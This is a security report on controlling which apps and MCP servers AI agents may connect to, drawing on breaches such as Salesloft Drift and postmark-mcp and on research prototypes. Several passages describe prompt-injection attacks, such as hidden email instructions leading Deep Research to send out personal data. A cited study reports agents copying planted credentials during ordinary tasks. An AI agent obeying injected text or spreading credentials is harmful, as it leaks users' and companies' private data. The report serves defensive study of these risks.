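An attacker can buy a new domain for as little as a dollar, while the defender has to find it, judge it and add it to the blocklist. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports on a system that starts from one phishing address and searches for others in the same campaign. It found an average of 751 more malicious addresses per campaign. The check was fairly loose, since an address counted as malicious if any one of 90 security products flagged it. About a fifth of all the new addresses had no flags.

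The system generates rules that cover a whole campaign. These rules were ready a median of eight days before experts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, verified the address. An administrator can similarly block a whole domain, but a broad entry can also block legitimate apps. Lim and colleagues traced 96.6 percent of the phishing domains in their hosting analysis to Amazon's cloud, which many legitimate services also use.

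Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, made the best-known argument against blocklists in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He called the practice of listing known threats "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, whereas Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his computer. He thought it absurd to track the 75,000 when he could list the 30 and let nothing else run. In his view, paying a security company to maintain the longer list didn't solve the problem, because the list would still miss new threats.

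Ranum also described a banking website he had worked on. His client wanted to divert known attacks, but he persuaded the client to let through only requests that matched a complete list of valid addresses instead. He reported that the site had held up well, though this is one case from his own work, with no similar site for comparison.

Ranum's numbers don't carry over to agent apps. Confirmed malicious skills were rare in the catalogues that Liu and colleagues searched, so a list of them would be short enough to maintain, but they are hard to find. Listing the good apps is also harder than in Ranum's example, because a company's departments may need hundreds of different apps and keep asking for new ones. But the company can at least ask its staff which apps they use, while attackers won't reveal which apps are malicious.

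### Access that survives the block

After the company in the illustration blocks the malicious app, it still has to deal with 90 existing connections. Restricting a service in Google Workspace automatically cuts off untrusted apps, but Microsoft's recent policy changes left existing connections open.

In ChatGPT, the result depends on which setting the administrator or user changes. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the app or revoke access already granted at the account provider. The table compares this with other changes.

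| Change in ChatGPT | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Set the app to "Always ask" | Makes ChatGPT ask before each use | The connection and the provider's consent |
| Choose "Disable new actions" | Keeps actions that the app adds later switched off | Every action already enabled |
| Restrict accounts by verified domain | Blocks new connections from work accounts to outside workspaces | Connections that users made earlier |
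| Disconnect one account | Stops ChatGPT from using that account | The user's other accounts, and possibly a link at the provider |
| Disable the app for the workspace | Stops all members from using the app | The plugin that included it, and skills that don't need the app |

The last row matters if the harmful part is a skill in the plugin. Disabling the app would leave the skill's instructions in place, so the administrator has to remove the plugin too.

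Cutting off a malicious app completely takes several steps:

1. Disable the app in every agent product that staff use, and disconnect each linked account. A user may have connected both a work mailbox and a shared one.
2. Revoke the app's consent at the account provider, where it may appear under the name of an MCP server's operator.
3. Replace any passwords or API keys that the app could have read, because they work without the connection.
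4. Look for changes the app made. A mail-forwarding rule, for example, keeps sending out copies after the token has stopped working.

Blocking an app doesn't retrieve data it has already copied. Text from the app can also remain in old conversations, because OpenAI keeps app results for as long as the workspace is set to keep chats. If that text includes a prompt injection, the model could read it again when someone continues the conversation.

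Damage from local servers is harder to undo because it may happen during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4 percent of the malicious Python packages in its analysis attacked during installation. Blocking such a server a week later stops it from loading, but doesn't recover anything the installer stole or remove anything it left on the computer, so the computer also needs to be inspected.

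Copies of malicious code can also remain available after the original is removed. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined malicious modules for Go, a programming language, whose source code had disappeared from GitHub. It found that modules could still be downloaded from the proxy that distributes Go code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages in public copies of PyPI. A company should therefore search its own computers and package stores for a bad server, even after the original source has gone.

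### What blocklists do well

A blocklist is the quickest way to stop a known threat without disturbing other work. When Vercel disclosed its breach, an administrator at another company could have marked Context AI's tool as Blocked in Google Workspace that day, without reviewing any other app. A blocklist works even better when it also disables copies people have already installed, as Chrome has done since version 117 with extensions Google labels as malicious.

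A blocklist also suits bans made for legal or policy reasons, because the app to block is already known. Suppose a hospital's lawyers decide that a transcription service may not receive patient data. The service has no reason to change its name to evade the block, so the administrator can block it immediately, though she should check for other ways the agent could reach it.

A blocklist can also be combined with an allowlist and take precedence over it, as in Claude Code and Copilot. The delays described above then matter less, since an app that nobody has heard of isn't on the allowlist either. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post about Ranum's essay, accepts blocklists for spot fixes and in helper roles like this one, but considers them fatally flawed as the main defence.

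Agent vendors can run their own blocklists, as OpenAI does for malicious domains. A vendor with many customers can use a report from one to protect the others, and no administrator has to maintain the entries. But security companies may not know about a threat that a catalogue's operator has already found. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus products, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95 percent of them.

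## What goes wrong when only approved apps may connect?

Under an allowlist, the remaining danger comes from the approved apps. Attackers may break into the company behind an app, the developer may change the app, or the app may pass hostile text to the agent. An app can also stay approved after the reason for approving it no longer applies.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, an attacker stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors on business websites. Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

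Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's security investigation firm, to find out how the attacker got those tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and copied code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that Drift stored for its customers.

Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. The attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted the tokens just as it did when Drift used them.

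Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). That count is a minimum because it excludes companies that were still investigating or had chosen not to say whether they were affected.

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, reported that the attacker entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it (Cloudflare, 2025). On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys or passwords into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

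Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. A reviewer assessing a chat tool might think mainly about those visitors' messages, but the connection also gave access to years of support correspondence if the company kept it in the same place.

The companies involved took several weeks to cut off access completely:

| Date in 2025 | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app store |
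| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google reports that the attacker also used tokens from Drift Email, revokes them, and disables Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back, with some connections still off |

The attacker had finished with Cloudflare three days before Salesloft revoked the tokens, and Cloudflare didn't learn of the theft until three days after they were revoked.

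Salesloft could cancel the affected OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys behind them. But it had to ask customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys to revoke those keys themselves.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. This was wrong, as Google found that the attacker had also read mail from a very small number of Workspace accounts through Drift Email. Elastic, a software company, wasn't notified but checked its systems anyway. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. When an approved app is breached, a company should therefore check everything it has connected to that app, even if the first announcement mentions only one service.

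An allowlist wouldn't have prevented the thefts, because Drift was an established product that its customers had chosen deliberately. A company might have prevented them by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's internet addresses. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and the attacker's requests came from others, including some on the anonymising network Tor, so the stolen token would probably have been useless. This check wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's systems.

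A company can also approve an app without connecting it to everything the app supports. The security company Sophos used Drift but hadn't linked it directly to Salesforce, and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025).

The closest case from 2026 is the theft at Context AI, described earlier. Unlike Drift, which its customers had approved, Context AI's tool didn't need anyone's approval at Vercel.

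### An email server that started copying the mail

Postmark is a service that other companies' software uses to send email. It publishes code on GitHub for an MCP server that lets an agent send mail through a Postmark account. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp.

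The package's first versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, the security company that discovered it, says the copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also records that the package became malicious in that version. Postmark confirmed the theft and said it had never published its MCP server on npm.

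According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, about two days later. Koi, though, presents the case as a tool that gained people's trust before it turned malicious, and warns that an app can behave well for months first.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20 percent were in active use, or about 300 organisations. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. That figure includes the harmless versions, and one user or an automated system can download a package many times, so the true number of victims may be much lower than 300. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

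A reviewer who read the code on 16 September would have found nothing malicious. If she had then allowed the command that starts the package, the allowlist entry would still have matched after the change. But she could have rejected the package without reading any code by checking Postmark's documentation, which didn't mention an npm package.

Asking the user to confirm each email wouldn't have exposed the theft, because the server added the extra recipient after it received the agent's request. The user would have seen only the recipient she expected. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but as Koi points out, this didn't remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

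Checking the publisher is less useful when attackers tamper with the real publisher's package. In November 2025, OSV (2025) listed three malicious versions of an MCP server on npm under the name of Postman, which makes API testing tools. The entry links to reports of a wider attack on prominent npm packages. A reviewer who confirmed that the server came from Postman's own npm account would still have approved a package that later had malicious versions.

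Apps can also change owners after a company approves them. SpyCloud, a security company that once used Drift, notes that Salesloft acquired Drift in 2024. A company that approved Drift before then had assessed a different owner, but its allowlist entry could still match after Salesloft took control of the tokens.

### Pinning a version

An administrator can control changes to a local server by pinning its version, which means approving one exact release. If an allowlist permits `npx -y postmark-mcp`, the computer may download the newest release, whereas `npx -y postmark-mcp@1.0.15` limits it to version 1.0.15. Claude Code compares the whole command, so a user who wanted version 1.0.16 would need a new allowlist entry.

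A pinned server doesn't receive security fixes until someone approves a newer version. The pin also may not cover the other packages the server depends on, so npx can download newer releases of them when it installs the server, and any of those releases could be malicious. To control these packages too, a company has to review the server together with all of them and distribute that exact copy.

Pinning also lets the administrator wait for other people to find problems, but a short wait may not be enough. OSV listed the malicious version of postmark-mcp nine days after its release. A company that waited a week and then checked OSV would have found no warning.

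### When a remote app adds new actions

Customers can't pin a remote app in the same way, because its operator can change the code at any time. OpenAI instead gives administrators three settings for what ChatGPT does when an app adds actions. The table shows their effect on a mail app that adds one action to search archived mail and another to forward messages, then changes its existing "send" action to secretly copy each message to a stranger.

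| Setting for new actions | New search action | New forwarding action | Altered "send" action, if already enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | On | On | Stays on |
| Only enable new read actions | On | Off | Stays on |
| Disable new actions | Off | Off | Stays on |

The settings apply only to actions that the app adds later, so none of them would have stopped a change to an existing action, such as the one in postmark-mcp.

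The middle setting can also expose more data than it appears to. If the company approved an app for reading a shared inbox, and the app later adds a way to read private messages, ChatGPT will turn on the new feature automatically.

An administrator may choose the most permissive setting without meaning to. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, when she selects both "Read actions" and "Write actions" for an app, ChatGPT also selects the setting that enables every action the app adds in future. To approve only the current actions, she has to change that setting to "Disable new actions", which lets her review each new action before staff can use it. Some apps don't have these controls, so she can only decide who may use the app.

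Administrators can refresh a custom MCP app's list of tools without setting the app up again. A company could review the tools again at each refresh, comparing their names and descriptions with the ones it approved before.

### Checking the server again at every call

A list of actions doesn't show which program carries them out. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the program itself each time an agent makes a sensitive request to a remote server.

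Suppose an agent has permission to update ticket T-17 in a support system. Before the agent's request arrives, the system's operator may have gone back to an old version with a known flaw, or begun routing requests through another company's server without telling anyone. The agent's OAuth token would still work after either change.

Under the proposal, the request goes through four steps:

1. The agent's host application sets the limits of the call. These include the tool, the ticket it may change, and any other services that may take part.
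2. A verifier examines evidence of which software the operator is running and whether it is in an acceptable state. It signs a result that is valid for a short time.
3. Another service combines this result with the user's OAuth authorisation and the limits. It issues a lease, a short-lived permit that works only for the original sender.
4. A gate on the operator's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. It refuses the call if the software doesn't match, the verifier's result is too old, or the request exceeds the limits.

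Low-risk reads can skip these steps if both sides' policies allow it. Metere's signed file covers only a description of the server, whereas this proposal also covers the running software.

The team built a prototype and compared it with four simpler designs. They tested six kinds of misuse, including calls to the wrong tool and attempts to reuse a permit for a later step. All five designs let every legitimate task through.

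| Design | Kinds of misuse blocked, out of six | Time within which 95 percent of normal calls finished |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth alone | 0 | 12.20 ms |
| Software check when the agent first connects | 0 | 17.30 ms |
| Permit with limits but no software check | 4 | 11.57 ms |
| Rules on the content and order of calls, but no software check | 5 | 11.06 ms |
| Full proposal | 6 | 15.34 ms |

The table is weak evidence that checking the software helps, since a design without that check blocked five of the six kinds of misuse. A separate test with 190 attacks provides better evidence. The full design blocked all of them, but without the software check it let 30 through, all involving software that was compromised, substituted or different from what the lease specified.

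The check also has to be recent. When the gate accepted only results up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attack that exploited the delay between the check and the call. It blocked 60 percent with a limit of half a second and none with a limit of five seconds. These figures depend on the timing chosen for the simulated attacks, but a check made when the agent connects is clearly poor evidence of what software is running an hour later.

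The researchers ran the main tests in a local simulation and also simulated the evidence about the operator's software. They wrote the attacks themselves and claim only that a prototype is feasible. In real use, the added delay could be longer than the 3 milliseconds they measured. The operator would have to install the gate and make sure no request could bypass it.

The operator also decides which software is acceptable, so the design offers little protection against a dishonest operator. A developer like the one behind postmark-mcp could declare the malicious update acceptable, and the verifier would confirm that the server was running that update. The proposal also doesn't cover malicious programs on the user's own computer, where postmark-mcp ran.

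### Hostile text from an honest app

An approved app can carry a prompt injection to the agent even if the app has passed every review and hasn't changed since. In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed such a case involving Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information and writes reports. Radware showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the agent send personal data to an outsider when the user asked it to go through her Gmail inbox. Gmail only delivered the message. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

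That fix dealt with one route, so a company that approves a mail app should still expect some hostile messages to reach the model.

An administrator can judge how exposed an approved app is by asking who can put text into it. Only staff can write in most internal wikis, but anyone can email a public address or open an issue in many public software projects. Outside text is less obvious in an app like Salesforce, which is usually a tool for staff. Cloudflare's Salesforce account contained support cases with text from customers, so an agent reading those cases would read text from outside the company.

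ChatGPT's Parameter Constraints offer a partial remedy. They let an administrator restrict what the model can put in its requests to an app. OpenAI's examples include limiting mail searches to messages from approved senders and limiting ChatGPT to GitHub issues in the company's own repositories. In effect, the company adds an allowlist of content sources to its allowlist of apps.

Restricting whose messages an agent can read works best when its job involves a small group of people. For example, an agent that collects weekly figures from six regional managers doesn't need to read anyone else's mail. A customer service agent has to read messages from strangers, so restricting senders would stop it from doing its job. The restriction also doesn't help if someone takes over an approved sender's account, or if an approved sender forwards a hostile message without noticing the instructions in it.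 In those cases the company has to rely on limiting what the agent can do after reading the message.

### Approvals that outlive their purpose

SpyCloud was no longer a Drift customer when the attacker used the stolen tokens in August 2025, but its old Drift connection still gave access to its Salesforce data. SpyCloud revoked the token only after it learned of the incident. It believes the attacker reached standard customer records but none of the systems behind its products.

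Secureworks had also used Drift, but according to Sophos, it shut down its account and all connections to it in April 2025, so the attacker had no working connection to exploit four months later. The difference between the two companies was probably whether someone removed the connection after the company stopped using Drift. Cancelling a subscription doesn't revoke the app's access token, and the people who cancel may not know the token exists.

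Unused entries can soon make up much of a list. Suppose a company approves 40 apps a year, and each year its staff stop using a fifth of the apps still in use from earlier years. If nobody removes any entries, the list will have 200 apps after five years, about 66 of them unused. Those 66 may still have working tokens, and anyone may reconnect them without a new review.

Giving each approval an end date would prevent much of this. The administrator could record who asked for the app and why, and ask that person to renew the approval after a year. If the person has left or no longer needs the app, the administrator can remove the entry and revoke the tokens.

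After the Drift breach, Cloudflare disconnected every third-party service from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls. It also began replacing the credentials every week. Reconnecting services this way interrupts work, but it shows which ones people still need, because somebody has to ask for each one back.

A company's records of what it has approved can also be out of date. In ChatGPT, the label "Approved" on a Microsoft permission means the permission was part of the last approval completed through ChatGPT. A Microsoft administrator may have withdrawn it since, so OpenAI advises checking the current permissions in Entra.

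### Approvals without a review

An allowlist can also contain apps that nobody examined properly. Administrators will hear complaints if they refuse an app or take too long to approve it, but are unlikely to hear any if they approve it without looking closely. There is little public data on how often this happens, partly because a careless approval usually leaves the same record as a careful one.

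Some administrative tools make it easy to approve many apps at once. ChatGPT lets an administrator change the availability of up to 25 plugins together, and each plugin may contain several apps. OpenAI tells administrators to review the affected plugins before confirming the change, but an administrator can approve them all without opening any. Bulk approval is useful when a security team has already examined the plugins, but it is risky when the administrator chose them because their names were familiar.

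Administrators may approve actions that don't exist yet. They do this when they turn on the setting that enables all new actions, and they can also do it on ChatGPT's screen for reviewing Microsoft permissions. That screen lets an administrator review permissions for actions labeled "Upcoming", which aren't available yet. Granting those permissions early avoids a second request later, but the administrator can't test what the actions will do.

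For urgent requests, a temporary approval is safer than a permanent one. If a team needs a translation app for a meeting tomorrow, the administrator could allow it for that team for a week, mark it as unreviewed, and block its access to confidential files. She would have to review the app before extending the approval. If she didn't, the team would lose access and would probably remind her.

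## How much does an allowlist reduce exposure?

Exposure means the data and actions that connected apps can reach, weighted by the chance that one of those apps is malicious, compromised or misused. An allowlist reduces the number of apps, and reviewing them may reduce the chance that any one causes harm. But neither changes what an approved app can reach, so a company that goes from 40 connected apps to eight hasn't necessarily reduced its exposure by four fifths.

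### A simple model

Suppose a company connects n apps to its agents, and each app has the same chance p of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that no app is compromised that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 2 percent, the chance of at least one compromise a year is 55 percent with 40 apps and 15 percent with eight. If the review also halves p, the chance with eight apps falls to about 8 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because neither p for agent apps nor the effect of a review on it is known. The table shows results for other values.

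| Yearly chance per app (p) | 40 apps | 8 apps | 8 apps, with p halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 2% | 55% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% | 99% | 57% | 34% |

The overall chance of a compromise falls almost in proportion to the number of apps when p is small. If p is large, even a company with only eight apps will probably have a compromise within the year, so it needs both fewer and safer apps.

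### Apps that fail together

Compromises aren't independent, because many apps rely on the same software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions a flaw in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads. The flaw let a malicious server run code on the machine that connected to it. Several of a company's approved connections could depend on a package like this.

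Suppose the 40 apps fall into eight groups of five, and the apps in each group share a component that attackers have a 2 percent chance of breaking each year. The chance of at least one incident is 15 percent instead of 55 percent, but each incident exposes five apps. If the company approves only one app from each group, the chance of an incident stays at 15 percent. The allowlist still helps, because each incident exposes one app instead of five.

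Cutting the number of apps from 40 to eight lowers the average number compromised from 0.8 to 0.16 a year. This average is the same whether or not apps tend to be compromised together, so it is a safer figure to plan with than the chance of at least one compromise.

### Losses fall more slowly than the number of apps

Some compromises cost far more than others. A company can estimate its expected yearly loss by multiplying each app's chance of being compromised that year by the loss a compromise would cause, then adding up the results.

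The apps that a company approves first often hold most of its data, such as mail, shared files and customer records. Suppose a compromise would cost $500,000 for each of the eight approved apps and $25,000 for each of the other 32. With p at 2 percent, the expected loss is $96,000 a year with all 40 apps and $80,000 with only the eight. Cutting the number of apps by 80 percent therefore reduces the expected loss by only 17 percent.

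The saving is much larger if the refused apps can reach important data. A small tool for making slides may store almost no data itself but have access to the user's whole mailbox. In the second and fourth rows of the table, ten of the 32 refused apps have this kind of access, so a compromise of any of them would also cost $500,000.

| Illustrative case | 40 apps | 8 approved apps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
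| Refused apps reach little | $96,000 | $80,000 | 17% |
| Ten refused apps reach important data | $191,000 | $80,000 | 58% |
| Refused apps reach little, and review halves p | $96,000 | $40,000 | 58% |
| Ten reach important data, and review halves p | $191,000 | $40,000 | 79% |

An administrator can find the row closest to her company by checking what access staff have granted to unapproved apps. If most of those apps can read only the user's name and email address, an allowlist will reduce the expected loss only a little. If several can read mail, it could remove more than half of the loss.

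In every row, at least $40,000 of expected loss remains, all of it from approved apps. The Drift breach is an example of such a loss.

### One app supplies the data and another sends it out

The model so far treats each app separately, but an agent can carry data from one app to another. Errico and colleagues give the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse (a central store of business records), the project trackers Linear and Jira, email, and a customer support system. Each connection helps with her daily work. But anyone who can open a support ticket, even without a warehouse account, can hide instructions in it, and an agent that follows them might fetch warehouse records and email them to a stranger.

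The paper uses the software developer Simon Willison's term for this combination, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The product manager's apps would typically provide all three:

| App | Text from outsiders | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data warehouse | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Linear and Jira | If customers can file issues | Yes | If outsiders can read the issues |
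| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer support | Yes | Yes | Yes, in replies |

A company could reasonably approve every app in the table, and an allowlist would then not block the combination. Even with email disconnected, the agent could still send the records in a reply to the ticket.

Among n apps, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which one app could supply private data or hostile text and the other could send data out. An allowlist that cuts 40 apps to 8 reduces the number of pairs from 1,560 to 56, or by 96 percent. That figure greatly overstates the benefit, because most of the pairs are harmless and an attacker needs only one that works. If the allowlist includes both the warehouse and the mail app, an attacker can still try to use that pair.

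Counting the ways private data can leave the company is more useful than counting the apps on the allowlist. Suppose the list has eight apps, of which six hold private data and the other two can send data outside the company. That makes 12 pairs in which the agent could read private data from one app and send it out through the other. Removing one of the six apps leaves ten pairs. Turning off sending in one of the other two leaves six, and turning it off in both leaves none.

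A reviewer who checks apps one at a time would miss most of these combinations. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, tested 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. About 130 of the servers could bring in outside text, about 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out, but only two could do all three. Two is probably an undercount, since a full mail app can do all three by itself and the team couldn't plant test data in every service. They also built ten chains of tools and made private data leak through nine of them.

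### What experiments show about combinations

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured how much more often attacks from one hostile server succeed when the agent has other connections. The attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with only the hostile server connected, 67.1 percent with three servers in total, and 78.3 percent with five. The models dated from 2024 and current agents may resist better, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves. Going from five servers to three lowered the success rate only modestly while the hostile server was still connected, so in this experiment an allowlist would have helped most by keeping that server out.

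They also tested limits on moving data between servers:

| Rule for moving data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user first | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the attack success rate and lowered the task completion rate by about seven percentage points. A complete ban stopped most attacks, but also about a third of the tasks that the agent could otherwise finish. Instructing the model not to move data without confirmation was less effective, and 47.2 percent of attacks still succeeded. *Trivial Trojans* (2025), which demonstrates how banking data can be stolen through a second server, notes that users had no ready way to set boundaries between servers.

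Data can also spread without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary office and programming tasks using eight trusted servers. The researchers planted fake passwords and keys in the files and databases, then checked whether the agents copied them somewhere new. They separately counted tasks that told the agent to copy everything. In the other tasks, such as writing a summary or report, the agent didn't need to include the credentials, but it spread them in 11.5 to 41.3 percent of runs, depending on the model.

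The five models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to old models. However, rates may be lower in real offices, because the researchers had filled the workspace with credentials and some of the copying was between folders rather than between apps. Detailed instructions reduced the rate to as little as 0.3 percent for one model, but they worked less well for others, and general reminders did little. A company could check all eight servers, find nothing wrong with any, and still have this problem.

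In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef reports that 9 percent of setups with one server were high-risk, compared with 52 percent with three servers and 92 percent with ten. Yosef's company, Pynt, sells API security. If each server independently had a 9 percent chance of being high-risk, the formula above would give 25 percent for three servers and 61 percent for ten. The higher figures may reflect dangerous combinations, but they also depend on what Pynt counts as high-risk. The 9 percent is the share of one-server setups rated high-risk, not the chance of an attack, so it can't be used as p in the model, although Pynt (2025) calls it an "exploitation risk".

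### Limiting one mailbox

Since approved apps account for so much of the remaining exposure, a company also has to limit what each one can do. Suppose an office manager uses an agent to read emails from suppliers and send a weekly summary to her colleagues. Her company has approved the mail app for all 300 employees, and the app can read, send and delete messages and change mailbox settings. A stranger then sends her an email containing hidden instructions for the agent to send the company's contracts to an outside address.

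The company could start by making the app available only to the five people in purchasing who need it. That protects the other 295 mailboxes, but not the office manager's.

Next, the administrator could narrow the scopes to reading and sending. Even someone who stole the token could then no longer use it to delete messages or change settings. The agent could still send the contracts, because the weekly summary requires permission to send.

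Action controls can limit the agent further and matter most for apps with many functions. Errico and colleagues counted more than 90 tools in GitHub's official MCP server, including ones that delete files. An administrator who approves that app without choosing among its actions has approved all of them. The paper recommends a separate allowlist of tools for each role, so that, for example, analysts can read data and engineers can also change it.

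On Claude's Enterprise plan, an administrator can allow a tool, block it or require approval separately for each role, according to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*. In one example, people can search Jira but do nothing else there. Claude doesn't see the blocked tools, so if someone asks it to create a ticket, it replies that it has no tool for that.

If someone has several roles, the most permissive setting applies. The office manager's purchasing role might block sending mail, but if she also has an events role that allows it, Claude can send mail for her. Anthropic warns administrators when roles conflict and lets them look up any member's combined permissions. To block an action for everyone, an administrator should use the organisation-wide policy, because no role can override it.

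None of these limits stops the stranger's request, since the agent has to be able to read outside mail and send messages, but parameter constraints can. OpenAI lets an administrator restrict the "to" field of an email to approved domains, so the agent could send the summary to colleagues but couldn't send the contracts to an outside address. The administrator would also need to restrict the "cc" and "bcc" fields if the app has them. ChatGPT has access to the constraint before it acts, so it can tell the user about the limit instead of failing without explanation.

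This closes only one way for data to get out. If the agent can also share files through Google Drive, the stranger could ask for that in the email instead. OpenAI offers a similar constraint that limits file sharing to approved domains. The administrator has to check every approved app that can send, share or publish, because the attacker can use any she misses.

The last control is to have the agent ask for confirmation before it sends a message. The office manager might then notice an unfamiliar address, but she might also approve it out of habit, as participants in the experiment by Song and colleagues did. It therefore helps if the agent asks only about important actions, such as the first message to a new recipient. One setting also doesn't necessarily cover every agent. OpenAI applies its app permissions to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but whoever builds a Workspace Agent, which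 colleagues can share, decides when that agent must ask.

The table compares how these controls work against three kinds of harm to the office manager's mailbox.

| Control | Hostile email asks for contracts | Thief uses a stolen token | Agent deletes mail by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the app to purchasing | No help, as she is in purchasing | No help | No help |
| Remove the scope for deleting | No help | Thief can't delete, but can read and send | Prevented |
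| Switch off the delete action | No help | No help | Prevented |
| Restrict recipients to colleagues | Outside address blocked | No help | No help |
| Confirm each change | She may notice | No help | She may notice |

No single control covers all three columns. Even with all the controls in place, the thief can still read the mailbox and send email from it, so the company depends on whoever stores the token to keep the token secure.

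In the model, these controls lower the loss from a compromise and leave the number of apps unchanged. Suppose an afternoon spent on mail and file settings cuts that loss from $500,000 to $100,000 for two of the eight approved apps. With p at 2 percent, this saves $16,000 a year, as much as the company saved by refusing all 32 minor apps in the first case. These figures are again only illustrative, and the controls save less if most compromises involve stolen tokens.

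### Limiting what a local server can reach

Action controls limit what an agent may ask an app to do, but not what a malicious local server does on its own. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, present a system that restricts the server itself:

1. The server's developer writes a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or contacting the internet. The categories are based on the permissions that Android phones use for apps.
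2. When the server starts, the user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address.
3. AgentBound runs the server inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, and blocks any access that the manifest and the user haven't allowed.

Each server gets an allowlist of resources and needs no changes. In the team's tests, the container added a few hundred milliseconds to startup and less than a millisecond to most operations.

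Existing servers don't come with manifests, so the researchers had language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. The manifests listed outgoing network access for 83.1 percent of the servers and permission to read files for 74.1 percent, so at least 57 percent must have needed both. A malicious server with both could read a private file and send it away without help from any other app, so the user's choice of folder and address is very important.

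The researchers report that 80.9 percent of the manifests were correct, but this figure comes from very few replies. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74 percent didn't respond. The published percentages work out to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion. The team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and these matched the automatic ones on 96.5 percent of the individual permissions. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the automatic versions, which would probably make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

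The team tested blocking on 15 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers rather than on the 296. The researchers wrote one of the 15 and took four from an earlier study and ten from a public security exercise. AgentBound stopped all the attacks from nine servers, none from five and some from one.

AgentBound blocked a fake Google Maps server from contacting an address that didn't belong to Google. But it didn't stop a server that told the time and carried a hidden instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. That attack succeeded because the payments still went through a service the user had allowed, and AgentBound can't distinguish proper use of a permission from harmful use.

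For the same reason, AgentBound would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying people's emails. The server needed to contact Postmark to send mail, and it sent the extra copies the same way. AgentBound also can't contain a remote server. It downloads and installs a server's package before it turns on the network limits, so a malicious installer could send out any files or keys already in the container. The container would still keep that installer away from the rest of the computer, whereas an ordinary allowlist doesn't isolate the commands it approves.

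### Has anyone measured the effect on incidents?

None of the studies discussed here measures whether organisations with app allowlists have fewer incidents involving agents, though such a study may exist. For now, the case for allowlists is based on models, laboratory tests and individual breaches.

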